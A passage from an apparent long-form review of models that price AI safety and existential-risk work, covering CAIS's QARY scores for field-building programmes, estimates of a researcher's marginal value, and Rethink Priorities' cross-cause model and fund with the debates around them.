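- *s* is the value of the participant's job relative to a research scientist's.
- *a* is ability.
- *h* is the share of working time spent on research.
- *v* is the relevance of the topic.
- *q* is productivity relative to the peak of a career.
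- *d* is the discount for research done later.
- *k* is the probability that the person still works in AI.

The modellers work this out twice, with the programme and without it, and count only the difference.

A professor has an *s* of 10, and an engineer or PhD student 0.1. For undergraduates, *s* depends on the chances that they will pursue safety seriously, enter a top PhD programme, and then find a job at a strong research institution. Ability varies much less, from 0.9 for the average student on one summer course to 1.5 for PhD students in a university group.

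Relevance is easiest to follow in the Trojan Detection Challenge, a prize competition. A "trojan" is a hidden flaw planted in an AI model so that a secret trigger makes it misbehave. CAIS rates the relevance of trojan research at 10. The modellers guessed that the scientists, professors and PhD students who entered would otherwise have spent half of their research on trojans and half on topics rated 0.1, for an average of 5.05. They also guessed that the contest would move 2% of this research to trojans, which raises the average only slightly, to 5.15, but does so for the rest of many careers.

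Discounting for time removes most of the value of a long career. CAIS values research a year from now at 20% less than research today, because young topics tend to grow exponentially, and a newcomer can influence a field of three people far more than a field of 300. At this rate, a career that starts in two years and lasts 58 is worth 2.9 years of research done now. If it starts in eight years, about when an undergraduate nearing their final year would finish a PhD, it is worth 0.75. Someone who thinks the best safety work has to wait for more advanced systems might instead value research 20% more for each year it is delayed. A research year eight years away would then be worth about 26 times as much as in CAIS's model.

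CAIS's model of stipends for undergraduates who take up safety research illustrates these adjustments. A headcount alone gives 560 QARYs per $1 million. Adjusting for the jobs that students might get raises this to 2,600, and adjusting for ability and relevance raises it to 18,000. The last adjustment, for productivity, people leaving AI and the discount, cuts it to 340.

### A factor of 6,000

| Programme | QARYs per $1 million | QARYs | Cost |
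|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, ten days for selected high-school students | 4.7 | 43 | $9,000,000 |
| MLSS, a summer course for undergraduates | 19 | 6.4 | $330,000 |
| Student group at a top university | 140 | 50 | $350,000 |
| Stipends for undergraduates | 340 | 17 | $50,000 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | 390 | 26 | $65,000 |
| Safety workshop at NeurIPS | 3,300 | 360 | $110,000 |
| Safety social at NeurIPS | 29,000 | 150 | $5,200 |
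| For comparison: a talented scientist, funded for a year | 170 | 84 | $500,000 |
| For comparison: a talented PhD student, funded for five years | 35 | 8.7 | $250,000 |

The social was for people interested in safety who were attending NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. The social scores about 6,000 times as high as the Atlas Fellowship.

Nearly all of this gap comes from the cost per head. The figures imply about 110 Atlas students at about $80,000 each, and about 310 people at the social at $17 each. The benefit per head is similar, at 0.38 QARYs for a student who spends ten days on the fellowship and 0.49 for a guest at the social. The social's figure is hard to believe, because it amounts to about 1,000 hours of an average scientist's work per guest, and the modellers' rough count of guests included anyone who stayed for more than five minutes.

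Atlas's organisers were too busy to discuss the inputs, so the modellers estimated them and tried to err on the generous side. The fellowship taught general reasoning as well as AI safety, but QARYs don't count the value of the general reasoning. CAIS ran several of the programmes that did better, though it also ran MLSS, which came second from last and which it had already discontinued.

### The objections to the weights

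A commenter who ran the published code was surprised that a social could produce half a research year per guest. The model counts a professor as ten scientists, so the 310 guests count as about 680 scientists. In the model, the social raises the relevance of their research from 0.206 to 0.257, a gain of 0.051. The gain lasts 60 years, equivalent to 4.5 years after discounting. Multiplying 680 by 0.051 and by 4.5 gives about 157 QARYs, close to the published 150.

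The score stays high even if the effect is short-lived. If it disappeared after a year, the social would produce about 31 QARYs, or 6,000 per $1 million. If it disappeared after a month, the score would be about 560, still more than three times the score for funding a scientist. The gain of 0.051 is a more serious source of doubt, because nobody measured it.

When another commenter asked where such numbers came from, the modellers said they had asked people who had run the programmes what participants work on before and after. They then multiplied the answers by CAIS's own ratings of each topic. They called this "not a robust method for estimating such an important parameter", and recommended comparing participants' later research with that of a control group.

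They also argued that the ranking hardly depends on these guesses. The assumed effect on a participant's relevance differs between the professional programmes by a factor of only about two, while the cost per participant differs by a factor of about 20 and the average value of the participants' jobs by about seven. The commenter replied that the ranking would certainly change if workshops changed a hundred times as many minds as socials. That arithmetic seems right to me. The factor of two is small because the same people guessed similar numbers for every programme, so it can't be evidence that the actual effects are similar.

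Readers asked how funding one scientist for one year could produce 84 research years. In the model, this scientist is ten times as able as the average and works on a topic ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness, which gives 100 research years before small deductions for time and productivity. A commenter who searched the code found every ability setting at one and asked where the ten came from. The ability assumption affects the choice between running programmes and paying researchers, because with average ability the scientist's score falls from 170 to 17 per $1 million, just below the summer course that CAIS had dropped.

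The ratings of topics matter even more. The modellers tried a hypothetical version of the Trojan Detection Challenge with $15,000 less in awards and a new subject, how to make AI systems averse to gaining power, which CAIS rates at 100. The score rose from 390 to 9,900. The modellers acknowledge that a programme's result could differ a thousandfold between two plausible views about relevance. QARYs leave out the size of the future, but they still depend on a judgement about which research will matter, and that judgement can rate a few topics far above the rest.

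CAIS's modellers meant the results to inform decisions, not to settle them. They called most of the inputs first-pass guesses, often made after "a short moment of thought", and did not conclude that a programme with a low score should close. One reason is that socials can't be scaled up indefinitely. A donor with $1 million cannot buy 29,000 research years through them, because the event costs $5,200 and only so many people at a conference would come. The assumed attendance of 310 is already slightly above the 150 to 300 guests that organisers of a similar event at ICLR, another machine-learning conference, reported at their earlier socials.

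One reader asked whether the results had changed which programmes CAIS runs. It has at least kept holding socials. NeurIPS lists it and the UK's AI Security Institute as co-organisers of a panel and social on the safety of AI agents in December 2025. That is consistent with the model's results, but CAIS could easily have chosen to hold a cheap and popular event without them.

### What one more researcher adds

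QARY scores can help CAIS choose between a workshop and a summer course. Donors can use them to compare either programme with malaria nets, or with research on resilient foods, only if somebody decides what a research year is worth.

In 2022, Jordan Taylor, who was considering a career in AI safety, tried to estimate the value of a researcher. Taylor made a table of the expected impact under several sets of opinions and concluded that the career looks poor only to someone who is confident that the field will have plenty of staff, that its work will almost certainly fail, and that humanity will probably die out soon anyway. For scenarios in which safety work matters, Taylor gave the research community a 10% chance of averting a disaster that would otherwise happen, then divided that chance by the number of people in the field, so that with 1,000 people, each gets credit for one chance in 10,000.

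Carl Shulman objected that this gives the average researcher's impact, while someone deciding whether to join the field needs to know the impact of one additional researcher. He pointed out that a field of 500 people probably has much more than half the chance of success of a field of 1,000. He suggested assuming instead that each doubling of total effort removes a fixed percentage of the risk.

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, gives a reason to expect this pattern. If we have very little idea how hard a problem is, it might take ten researcher-years or ten thousand, and each doubling of effort adds about the same chance of solving it. Returns are then roughly logarithmic, as in the comparison with resilient foods, but here they depend on *x*, the total effort people will make before the solution is needed.

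If we apply this to Taylor's 10% and count from the first researcher, the first 500 people supply 9 of the 10 percentage points and the next 500 supply 1. The thousandth researcher adds about one chance in 69,000, a seventh of the average per researcher.

Shulman's version, in which each doubling removes a fixed share of the remaining risk, behaves in much the same way. Suppose that the risk is 10% when the field has 125 people, and that each doubling removes 5% of whatever risk is left:

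| Growth of the field | Risk before | Risk after | Chance that each newcomer averts the catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 to 250 | 10.00% | 9.50% | 1 in 25,000 |
| 250 to 500 | 9.50% | 9.03% | 1 in 53,000 |
| 500 to 1,000 | 9.03% | 8.57% | 1 in 111,000 |
| 1,000 to 2,000 | 8.57% | 8.15% | 1 in 233,000 |
| 2,000 to 4,000 | 8.15% | 7.74% | 1 in 491,000 |

Each doubling removes nearly as much risk as the one before, but that reduction is divided among twice as many people. The average chance for everyone who joined after the first 125 is 1 in 171,000, almost three times the chance for the last group.

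Shulman nevertheless expected Taylor's results to change only a little. If a doubling removes 5% of the risk, one more person in a field of 1,000 removes about one part in 13,500 of it, close to Taylor's one in 10,000. The two corrections differ because one holds fixed the 10% for the whole community and the other holds fixed the 5% per doubling, and there is little evidence for either number. A donor who trusts the 10% should divide the average by about seven, while one who trusts the 5% can leave Taylor's answer nearly as it was but implicitly believes that the community as a whole achieves far more than 10%.

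Taylor accepted the point and added a correction to the spreadsheet, with a question about how much worse things would be if the field were half its size. Another commenter doubted that anyone could know the shape of the curve. Returns might increase for a while, for example if a brilliant researcher's ideas only produce results once a whole organisation works on them.

The effort in *x* includes future work, so the value of a researcher today also depends on how much the field will grow. Cotton-Barratt compared work on AI that arrives within 20 years with work on AI that arrives later. His colleagues' median guesses were that the early case was about a fifth as likely as the later one but would receive a tenth as much work, and extra effort on the early case came out about three times as valuable. In a second model, where work today attracts more work later, effort on the later case came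 out 50% more valuable. The individual guesses varied widely. In the first model, work on the early case would be an eighth as valuable as work on the later case using the lowest of each guess, and about 150 times as valuable using the highest.

An average also hides how much researchers differ. Taylor's figures are for a random person in the field, but one reader thought that a handful of people would do most of the good, and that candidates can partly predict whether they will be among them. A donor who funds a particular researcher could partly predict this too.

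### Two estimates from 2026

Four years later Hazem Hassan, a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania, was choosing between safety research and founding a company in order to give away the profits. Hazem (2026), in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, set out to find a minimum value for the research career by choosing inputs that a sceptic would accept. The main ones are:

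- a 0.75% chance of an AI catastrophe
- a 5% cut in that risk for each doubling of research
- 1.7 quality-adjusted years of work by the new graduate before advanced AI arrives, out of about 15,000 for the whole field
- a 30% chance that nobody equally good would have filled the job
- 90 billion people at stake, including future generations

The career came out as equal to $13.6 million in donations to GiveWell's recommended charities, or 3,400 lives at $4,000 each. Matching it would take about $5.1 million a year in donations, after allowing for the chance that advanced AI soon makes them redundant. Multiplying the five inputs directly gives about 1,150 lives. With logarithmic returns, the next bit of research is worth about 1.5 times a proportional share of a doubling, which raises the total to 1,700, half of the 3,400. The spreadsheet must therefore treat at least one step differently,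 though a factor of two is a minor discrepancy in this field.

The result is proportional to the 30%, which Hazem calls a judgement call and doubts anyone could ever measure. The evidence offered for it is that applications to MATS, a large training programme for safety researchers, grow 1.8-fold each year, while the number of working researchers grows only 1.25-fold. This could mean that good candidates are rare, but it could equally mean that good jobs are rare and many capable people are waiting for each one, in which case 30% is too high. At 3%, the $5.1 million becomes about $500,000.

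Hazem took the calculator's default of 5% per doubling from a comment that Shulman had written four years earlier on Taylor's table. Shulman had written, as an illustration, that the results would be similar if a doubling were worth 5% to 10%. Hazem used the figure because nobody had produced anything better, and says openly that it has no empirical basis.

In May 2026 a member of Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, pointed out that the post had wrongly attributed the 0.75% to the group, whose published estimate from 2022 was 25%. Hazem had used an AI model to find sources, probably hadn't checked this one, and warned readers that other numbers might be wrong too. With 25%, the result would be about 33 times as high, or roughly $170 million a year. The forecaster thought the argument still held, because the mistake had made an already cautious estimate more cautious.

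But a cautious estimate of the benefit is not a lower bound if the work might do harm. Michael Dickens, whose own model had favoured the Good Food Institute, called the possibility of harm the biggest omission, because he believes that much past safety research did harm by speeding up commercial AI. In the same discussion, Yudkowsky went further and argued that the whole difficulty is having any positive effect, since even useless work does damage by taking attention away from better work.

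Hazem suggested a 90% chance that research lowers the risk and a 10% chance that research raises it by the same amount, which would reduce the estimate by only a fifth. If the two outcomes were equally likely, the expected value would be zero, whatever the other inputs. Dickens thought it more important for a newcomer to understand why earlier work had backfired than to add another input.

Other readers questioned the comparison with GiveWell, because a wealthy donor could fund AI safety research instead of malaria nets. If a researcher's year is worth $5.1 million in GiveWell donations and costs, say, $200,000, then funding that year does about 25 times as much good per dollar as donating to GiveWell. The choice between doing research and earning money to fund it is then much closer than the headline figure suggests. Hazem had chosen GiveWell to persuade people who care about global poverty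 and doubt the risk from AI.

*Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, a forum post from April 2026 that took its writer a couple of hours, gives three estimates in years of life. They were meant to be too low, about right and too high:

| Input | Low estimate | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life at stake | 83 billion | 500 billion |
| Chance that the field's research works | 1% | 50% |
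| Reduction in risk if it works | 1% | 5% |
| Researchers | 10,000 | 2,500 |
| Years of life saved per researcher | 830 | 5 million |

On the low estimate, a researcher saves about one life per year of work. On the median estimate, a researcher saves a life with about five minutes of work, and a year of research is worth £62.5 million in donations. The high estimate assumed that everybody lives until the heat death of the universe while the population grows by 2% a year, and the writer abandoned it when the calculator could not handle the calculation.

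The first two estimates differ by a factor of about 6,000. Guesses about whether research works account for a factor of 250, the number of researchers for four, and the years of life at stake for six. Neither estimate includes much of the far future, but the uncertainty is still enormous because it comes mostly from the effect of the research.

Neither estimate includes the probability of a catastrophe. This is correct if the reductions are in percentage points, so that the field removes 5 points of risk when it succeeds. If they are shares of the existing risk, which is how people usually think about doublings of effort, the result must also be multiplied by the probability of a catastrophe. The median AI expert put that probability at 3% in 2022, which would reduce the 5 million years to 150,000.

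The post also divides the field's total effect by the number of researchers, as Taylor did. This overstates the value of one more researcher, by an amount that depends on how much the field's total effort grows over the period. With logarithmic returns, the average value is 1.4 times the marginal value if effort doubles and 2.6 times if it grows tenfold. Either correction is small compared with the factor of 33 for the missing probability or 250 for the guess about success.

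### A price for the CAIS programmes

We can convert the CAIS table into lives if we assume that a QARY does as much as an average year among the 15,000 in Hazem's total and count only the 8 billion people now alive.

| Risk of catastrophe | Risk removed per doubling | Lives per QARY | Atlas Fellowship, cost per life | NeurIPS social, cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10% | about 20,000 | $10 | 0.2 cents |
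| 3% | 5% | about 1,200 | $180 | 3 cents |
| 0.38% | 5% | 150 | $1,400 | 23 cents |
| 0.38% | 1% | 29 | $7,200 | $1.17 |

GiveWell's best charities save a life for roughly $3,000 to $5,500. In the first three rows, even the programme that CAIS's model ranks last is more cost-effective than those charities. In the fourth row it isn't, but the social is still thousands of times more cost-effective than they are. The price of a research year changes by a factor of about 700 between the first row and the last, and it can change much more, or even become negative, if a donor counts future generations or a chance of harm.

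The programmes rank in the same order in every row where a research year has a positive value, because that value is the same for all of them. Counting only research years is therefore enough to compare programmes, and CAIS could improve its choice between a workshop and a course by following up participants, even if nobody ever agrees on the risk from AI. A donor deciding between AI safety and malaria nets also needs to know the value of a research year, which following up participants would not reveal.

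## Rethink Priorities' cross-cause model and fund, 2023 to 2026

In 2023 Rethink Priorities released the cross-cause cost-effectiveness model, software designed to let donors compare causes as different as AI safety and malaria nets. It estimates the cost-effectiveness of work on existential risk, global health and farmed animals in the same unit, years of healthy life per $1,000, and users can replace its inputs with their own. Michael Dickens helped to build it.

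The staff could not agree on the default inputs, so they told users not to put much trust in those defaults. In 2026 the organisation launched a fund that divides donors' money between causes, which required it to commit to one set of inputs.

### How the model represents a project

A user describes an existential-risk project by its cost, the chance that it has any effect, the chance that the effect is harmful, and the proportion by which it changes the yearly risk. The change lasts a few decades, after which the model uses the risk the user entered for later eras. The computer simulates 150,000 histories, randomly selecting in each whether the project works, fails or backfires, and whether a catastrophe follows. In most histories the project makes no difference. Where it does, the model counts all the years of human life that the project added or destroyed.

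By default the count stops in the year 3023, with a population no larger than the Earth can support. If a user extends it, humanity eventually spreads through space at a constant speed in every direction, so the settled volume grows with the cube of time. Suppose that people expand at speed *s* for *T* years before they die out, with *n* people per unit of volume. Adding up the population over time gives

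$$\text{person-years} = \frac{\pi}{3}\, n\, s^3\, T^4$$

Doubling *n* doubles the total, but doubling the speed multiplies it by 8 and doubling the survival time multiplies it by 16, so speed and survival time matter far more in the model than how good each life is. If a user gives the survival time, *T*, a lognormal distribution with a 90% interval from a tenth to ten times the best guess, as for charity A, the mean of *T*⁴ is about 6 million times its median.

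### The example AI projects

The model came with two example projects on AI. By default, the small one reduces absolute existential risk by between 0.000001 and 0.000055. The large one, the "AI Misalignment Megaproject", costs at least $8 billion and has about a 3% chance of success.

A commenter on the model found both sets of inputs too pessimistic and thought that anyone with $8 billion could do better than 3%. The commenter calculated that the megaproject's inputs imply about 0.6% less existential risk over the next century for $8 billion to $20 billion. Rethink Priorities replied that money alone may not solve the problem, because the technical work could be too hard for any amount of funding, or easy enough that other people would do it anyway. Someone would also have to persuade companies and governments to adopt any solution. Rethink Priorities conceded that a few billion dollars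 would probably have some effect, so the model should perhaps use a higher chance of making a difference and a lower chance that the difference is good.

Another commenter noticed that the 3% is really a 2.7% chance of having any effect, and that only 70% of those effects are good. The 0.6% also leaves out the harmful effects. If a backfire does as much damage as a success prevents, the net reduction falls to 0.24%.

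These percentages are presumably shares of the existing risk. If they were percentage points, a successful project would remove 22 points of risk, which is more than the total risk in most estimates. If the risk is 3%, the median AI expert's answer in the 2022 tournament, the megaproject has about a 1 in 7,900 chance of preventing extinction and about a 1 in 18,500 chance of causing it.

These odds help explain why the average kept changing sign between runs when the model allowed for a long future. A run of 150,000 histories contains about 19 in which the megaproject saves humanity and about 8 in which the project destroys humanity. The size of the future varies so widely that the largest of those 27 futures can outweigh all the others combined, and in about three runs out of ten the largest will be one that the project destroyed. For the small project, a run contains at most about 8 histories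 in which the project saves or destroys humanity, and may well contain none.

Rethink Priorities reported that existential-risk projects had the highest expected value of the three causes, given a long horizon and inputs that its staff found plausible. The best animal campaigns came out well ahead of the best global health charities, with somewhat more uncertainty. The existential-risk result depends heavily on the horizon. One commenter called 1,000 years far too short for anyone who cares about the whole future and several times too long for anyone who doesn't, and the team admitted it was a compromise.

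The defaults also rated a project against natural disasters about as highly as the two AI projects, although natural disasters are very unlikely to end humanity. This was because the model also counts catastrophes that kill many people without causing extinction, and over 1,000 years, preventing these accounts for much of the value of work on natural disasters. But the model leaves out disasters that people would survive but that are as bad as extinction, such as a permanent dictatorship or a takeover by AI. One reader thought that nearly all existential risk came from such disasters.

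### Why a high risk does not make reduction more valuable

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, gives a simple model of what reducing existential risk is worth in an appendix to *The Precipice* (2020). Suppose that every century of human life has the same value *v*, and that humanity has the same probability *r* of dying out in each century. If a century counts only when humanity survives it, the expected value of the future is

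$$V = v\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}(1-r)^i = \frac{v(1-r)}{r}$$

Now suppose that a project removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk and has no effect on later centuries. It raises the chance of surviving the century by *fr*. Survival secures this century's value and the expected value of everything after it, which together come to *v*/*r*. The project is therefore worth

$$fr \times \frac{v}{r} = fv$$

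In this model, removing all of this century's risk is worth one century of human life, whether the risk is 20% or 0.1%. A higher risk gives a project more to remove, but it also shortens the future that survivors can expect, and the two effects cancel exactly.

The result changes under the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that the risk is high now and will fall later. If the risk is *r* this century and a lower *ρ* in every later century, the same project is worth *fvr*/*ρ*. If the dangerous period lasts longer than this century, survivors still have to get through the rest of it.

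| Risk per century now | How long it lasts | Risk per century afterwards | Value of removing all of this century's risk, in centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | for ever | – | 1 |
| 0.1% | for ever | – | 1 |
| 20% | 1 century | 1% | 20 |
| 20% | 1 century | 0.01% | 2,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 century | 0.01% | 10 |
| 20% | 5 centuries | 0.01% | 820 |
| 20% | 20 centuries | 0.01% | 30 |
| 20% | 50 centuries | 0.01% | 1 |

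To get an astronomical value, a donor has to believe that the risk is high now, will soon drop, and will then stay far below 1% per century.

In companion work to the cross-cause model, Arvo Muñoz Morán of Rethink Priorities extended Ord's model so that the risk can change over time, later centuries can be worth more than earlier ones, and a reduction in risk can last. Each change can greatly affect the estimated value of reducing risk. If the risk is 20% per century, halving it for this century is worth half a century of human life, but halving it permanently is worth five centuries. If the value of a century grows in proportion to time, removing this century's risk is worth *v*/*r*, or five times this century's value at a risk of 20%. If it grows with the cube of time, removing the risk is worth about 600 times this century's value, though this assumes that humanity starts expanding into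 space immediately.

The cross-cause model allows for growth but rules out lasting reductions in risk. A reader objected that building a safe superintelligence could lower the risk permanently. Rethink Priorities suggested that someone who expects this within a century could enter a very low risk for later eras and treat the project as slightly raising the chance of reaching that point.

We can apply Ord's formula to the megaproject, with a cost of $14 billion, a 3% risk this century, a net reduction of 0.24% of that risk and a population of 10 billion in future centuries.

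| What survival secures | Years of life per $1,000 |
|---|---|
| 40 more years for each of 8 billion people now alive | 1.6 |
| 1,000 years with no further risk | 51 |
| An unlimited future with a 3% risk in every century | 170 |
| An unlimited future with a 0.01% risk in every later century | 51,000 |

A charity that saves a child's life for $3,000 to $5,500 adds about 11 to 20 years of life per $1,000, if the child lives for another 60 years. The megaproject is much less cost-effective than that if only people now alive count, but more cost-effective on each of the other assumptions, even with a constant risk. A donor who rejects the time of perils must also reject the astronomical figure, but may still have a reason to fund the project if they accept the other inputs and care about people who don't exist yet.

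### Thorstad's criticisms and the replies

In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that, on Ord's simple model, a very high existential risk is no reason to work on reducing it unless one also accepts the time of perils. People who consider the risk very high usually give that as a reason for such work. Thorstad examines several arguments for the time of perils, including the hope that humanity will grow wiser or become safer by settling other planets, and finds that none supports a fall in risk as large and as quick as the astronomical figures require.

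*Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, also by Thorstad, argues that several published calculations overstate the value of reducing risk. One error is to treat a small reduction in the risk over humanity's whole future as a modest achievement. At a risk of 1% per century, the chance of lasting a million years is about 2 in 10⁴⁴. Removing all of this century's risk would hardly change that. To raise the chance to one in a million, people would have to cut the risk in each of the 10,000 centuries by 86%.

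Another error is to ignore background risk, the danger from everything the project doesn't address. A project that prevents a pandemic can't secure a billion years of life if something else will probably end humanity within a few thousand. Thorstad also objects that the calculations assume an enormous population, though people may not have enough children to produce one. If the population halved every century, all future centuries together would contain only about twice as much life as the first.

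Rethink Priorities' model avoids the errors about time and background risk because it limits a project's effect to a few decades and lets users enter the risks that remain. It is more vulnerable to the objection about population because, although users can choose the number of people per star, the model requires the total population to grow with the settled volume once expansion begins.

A reader who commented on the model's announcement thought *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* was mostly mistaken, because it implicitly gives an astronomically low probability to civilisation spreading among the stars and becoming very hard to destroy. The arithmetic supports part of this reply. Suppose a donor is 99% sure that the risk will stay at 20% per century for ever, but thinks there is a 1% chance that it will fall to 0.01% after this century. Removing this century's risk is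 then worth 21 centuries on average, nearly all of which comes from the hypothesis the donor thinks unlikely. If the risk would instead fall to one in 100 million, the figure is 200,000. So Thorstad's doubts about the time of perils greatly lower the value only if a donor is nearly certain of them, or refuses to let a small probability decide the matter.

In the same discussion, one commenter proposed valuing survival of the time of perils at the equivalent of 10⁷⁰ happy lives, and complained that Rethink Priorities undervalued work on the long-term future by a factor of more than 10²⁰. A critic replied that with today's population, humanity would need a risk of about 10⁻⁶⁰ per century to last long enough for that many lives. The commenter expected a far larger population and almost no risk once technology had matured. Even a fairly low chance of such a future, multiplied by 10⁷⁰, is still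 close to 10⁷⁰.

The critic replied that people are bad at giving tiny probabilities to things they don't understand, and may think a future of 10⁷⁰ lives about as likely as one of 10⁵⁰. Under a power law with an exponent of 1, the probability density at 10⁷⁰ is only 10⁻⁴⁰ of the density at 10⁵⁰. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because larger futures also cover a wider range of values. The chance of at least 10⁷⁰ lives is 10⁻²⁰ of the chance of at least 10⁵⁰, which exactly offsets the 10²⁰-fold increase in lives. With a thinner tail, the larger futures stop mattering. Karnofsky and Kaas had arrived at the same condition in 2013.

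The critic also had a better objection. He accepted a reasonable chance of an astronomical future but doubted that a donation could make one much more likely. Another participant disagreed, arguing that if most of the danger lies in the next few centuries, people alive now are unusually well placed to reduce it. No formula settles this dispute, which is about *f* in Ord's notation. Users of the cross-cause model supply *f* themselves.

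### The ranking under risk aversion

Laura Duffy, another of the model's builders, studied how causes rank if a donor is averse to risk instead of maximising expected value. She chose a "moderate" level of aversion partly by intuition and partly from a Twitter poll. Rethink Priorities reported that about a third of the poll's risk-averse respondents would choose a gamble on saving 1,000 lives over saving 10 for certain only if the gamble's chance of success was above 5%. The two options have equal expected value at 1%.

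Duffy's rules covered three attitudes:

- Donors with difference-making aversion dislike the thought that their money achieved nothing or did harm.
- Donors who want to avoid the worst give extra weight to the worst ways the world could turn out, whoever is responsible.
- Donors with ambiguity aversion dislike gambles whose odds nobody knows.

Corporate campaigns to free hens from cages remained cost-effective under nearly every type and reasonable level of aversion. Work on existential risk is much more sensitive to the choice of rule. The megaproject, for example, prevents extinction in about 2.3 histories for every one in which it causes extinction, so a donor who minds doing harm more than 2.3 times as much as missing an equal benefit would rather not fund it. All of its benefits also fall within the best 0.02% of outcomes, so a donor who heavily discounts the best 2.5% would not fund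 it either.

Wanting to avoid the worst outcomes can have the opposite effect. The megaproject makes extinction slightly less likely on balance, so a donor who counts extinction among the worst outcomes, and gives those outcomes extra weight, should value the project above its expected value. For donors who consider a future full of suffering worse than an empty one, the same rule favours preventing that suffering, which may call for different projects. Ambiguity aversion counts against the megaproject, since the 2.7% and the 70% are guesses.

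When Rethink Priorities later launched its fund, a commenter named Vasco challenged the result for hens. Hens in different conditions eat different amounts of feed, which changes how much land farmers use and so how many ants and termites live in the soil. He estimated that these insects could matter more in total than the hens, and he had little idea whether the effect on them was good or bad. A donor averse to causing harm might then prefer to do nothing.

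Duffy answered that the organisation had no framework for applying such indirect effects consistently to every cause. Vasco replied that it did count effects more than 500 years away, which are also very uncertain. Duffy defended the difference by saying that researchers have developed ways to model extinction and broadly agree that preventing it is good, while nobody knows even the direction of the effect on soil animals. That is a practical reason for leaving soil animals out of a first version, but it doesn't show that the hen campaigns would pass the test if soil animals were included.

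### How the fund divides its money

Rethink Priorities (2026) announced its Cross-Cause Fund on 20 May. The fund passes donations on to eight other funds. Two cover global health (one of them run by GiveWell), three cover animal welfare, and three cover AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats.

The team first estimates what each fund achieves with additional money and how quickly that declines as the fund receives more. It then scores the funds under 14 worldviews that differ on the value of animals, the importance of the far future and the attitude to take to risk. For work on global catastrophes, the estimates mostly assume a "time of perils", in which the risk is high now but later falls. Duffy explained that this assumption makes the far future tractable to model and that many people in the field believe it. She also called it a weakness, because the risk might stay flat or rise and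 fall many times.

If the period beyond 500 years gets any meaningful weight, it supplies most of the expected value of preventing extinction. Five of the 14 worldviews, with 30% of the total credence, give no weight to anything more than a century away. A worldview that counts the far future may still imply rejecting a fund if it includes strong risk aversion and the fund might make extinction more likely.

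Combining the worldviews is the step that does most to stop the largest numbers from deciding everything. Suppose a donor gives 90% credence to a worldview on which only animal campaigns do any good, and 10% to one on which only AI safety does, but a billion times as much per dollar. One method, maximising expected choiceworthiness, multiplies each score by its credence and adds the results. AI safety wins by a factor of about 100 million and gets all the money. Another, Nash bargaining, treats the worldviews as negotiators. If *a* is the share for AI safety, it chooses the split that maximises

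$$(1-a)^{0.9} \times (10^9 a)^{0.1}$$

The maximum is at *a* = 0.1. It would stay there if the billion were a thousand or 10⁷⁰, because a constant factor doesn't move it. AI safety gets 10% because the donor gave 10% credence to the worldview that favours it.

The fund averages the allocations from several such methods. It used nine at its launch, and Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* describes a later version that uses six. Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* explains that the organisation prefers bargaining methods because they prevent one extreme view from taking the whole budget. In the example, weighting maximising expected choiceworthiness at 10% and Nash bargaining at 90% would give AI safety 19%.

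This helps to explain a surprising answer from Marcus Davis, who leads Rethink Priorities. At launch, the model cut the estimated value of every fund except the AI fund by 40%, because AI might cause a catastrophe or make other work pointless. A reader thought the cut was too small. Davis replied that raising it to 90% would not move much more money to AI, although it would reduce the other funds' estimated value to a sixth of what it was with the 40% cut. Work on catastrophic risks as a whole would get less money, probably because the larger cut would also apply to the nuclear and biological funds.

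The same reader gave the share for animal welfare at launch as 46%. The other 54% covered both global health and catastrophic risks, so work on existential risk got less than that. According to *Cross-Cause Fund*, Rethink Priorities is less confident in how it splits the catastrophic-risk money between AI, nuclear and biological risks than in the rest of the allocation, because the split depends on how much each contributes to the total risk.

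Webster reported in *Cross-Cause Fund* that the first round had distributed more than $700,000. The model splits a budget of $200 million in steps of $2 million, lowering each fund's score as that fund receives more money. The first round was about a third of one step. A donor with $700,000 acting alone might give it all to whichever fund came first. Rethink Priorities asks donors to think of themselves as part of a "megadonor" large enough to use up the best opportunities. That is sensible if many others will follow the same split, but so far the fund has distributed well under 1% of the assumed budget.

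### Conflicts of interest and the make-up of the team

Rethink Priorities depends on grants, some of them from organisations whose funds it now recommends. It has disclosed grants from Longview Philanthropy, the EA Animal Welfare Fund, the Navigation Fund and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). It has also done paid research for GiveWell and Coefficient Giving. One staff member advises the EA Animal Welfare Fund but takes no part in the fund's decisions about grants to Rethink Priorities.

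Six of the eight recommended funds belong to organisations that have funded Rethink Priorities, including Coefficient Giving, which runs the fund against lead exposure. GiveWell, a past client, runs a seventh. Only Sentinel Bio, the biological-risk fund, has no disclosed tie. Rethink Priorities says it analyses every fund independently and has no say in the funds' grants. This doesn't rule out bias, but the ties extend to all three causes, so they don't obviously favour existential risk over the other two.

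A commenter named Nick was more concerned about the researchers. He had asked Claude, an AI model, to rank their interests from their published work. Claude's answer described half the team as strong advocates for animals and none as having a special interest in global health. Two had worked closely on the estimates of how much animals matter, which strongly affect the result. Davis had been a manager of the EA Animal Welfare Fund, which received 13% of the allocation. Nick argued that equally able people can reach different answers with a model that involves perhaps hundreds of subjective choices, and that a mixed team would be safer, particularly as no other group was doing comparable work. He did not question the quality of the work.

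Davis agreed that every organisation in the field was biased, including his own. He said that the people on Nick's list were not the main contributors, that the project's leader had started out in global health research, and that global health staff had reviewed the assumptions. He added that Claude couldn't see unpublished work or where the researchers gave their own money. He had heard complaints that the team favoured each of the three causes, though he accepted that this didn't prove any of the complaints wrong. The organisation had published its inputs, so he asked critics to identify the specific ones that looked biased.

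Nick had taken his list from the team page linked from the fund's website, and felt that Davis had changed the subject from the researchers to the method. He also thought the organisation tended to defend its decisions rather than reconsider them. Davis apologised for any impression of defensiveness and said he took the responsibility of being the only such group very seriously. Nick praised the reply, and the exchange ended amicably.

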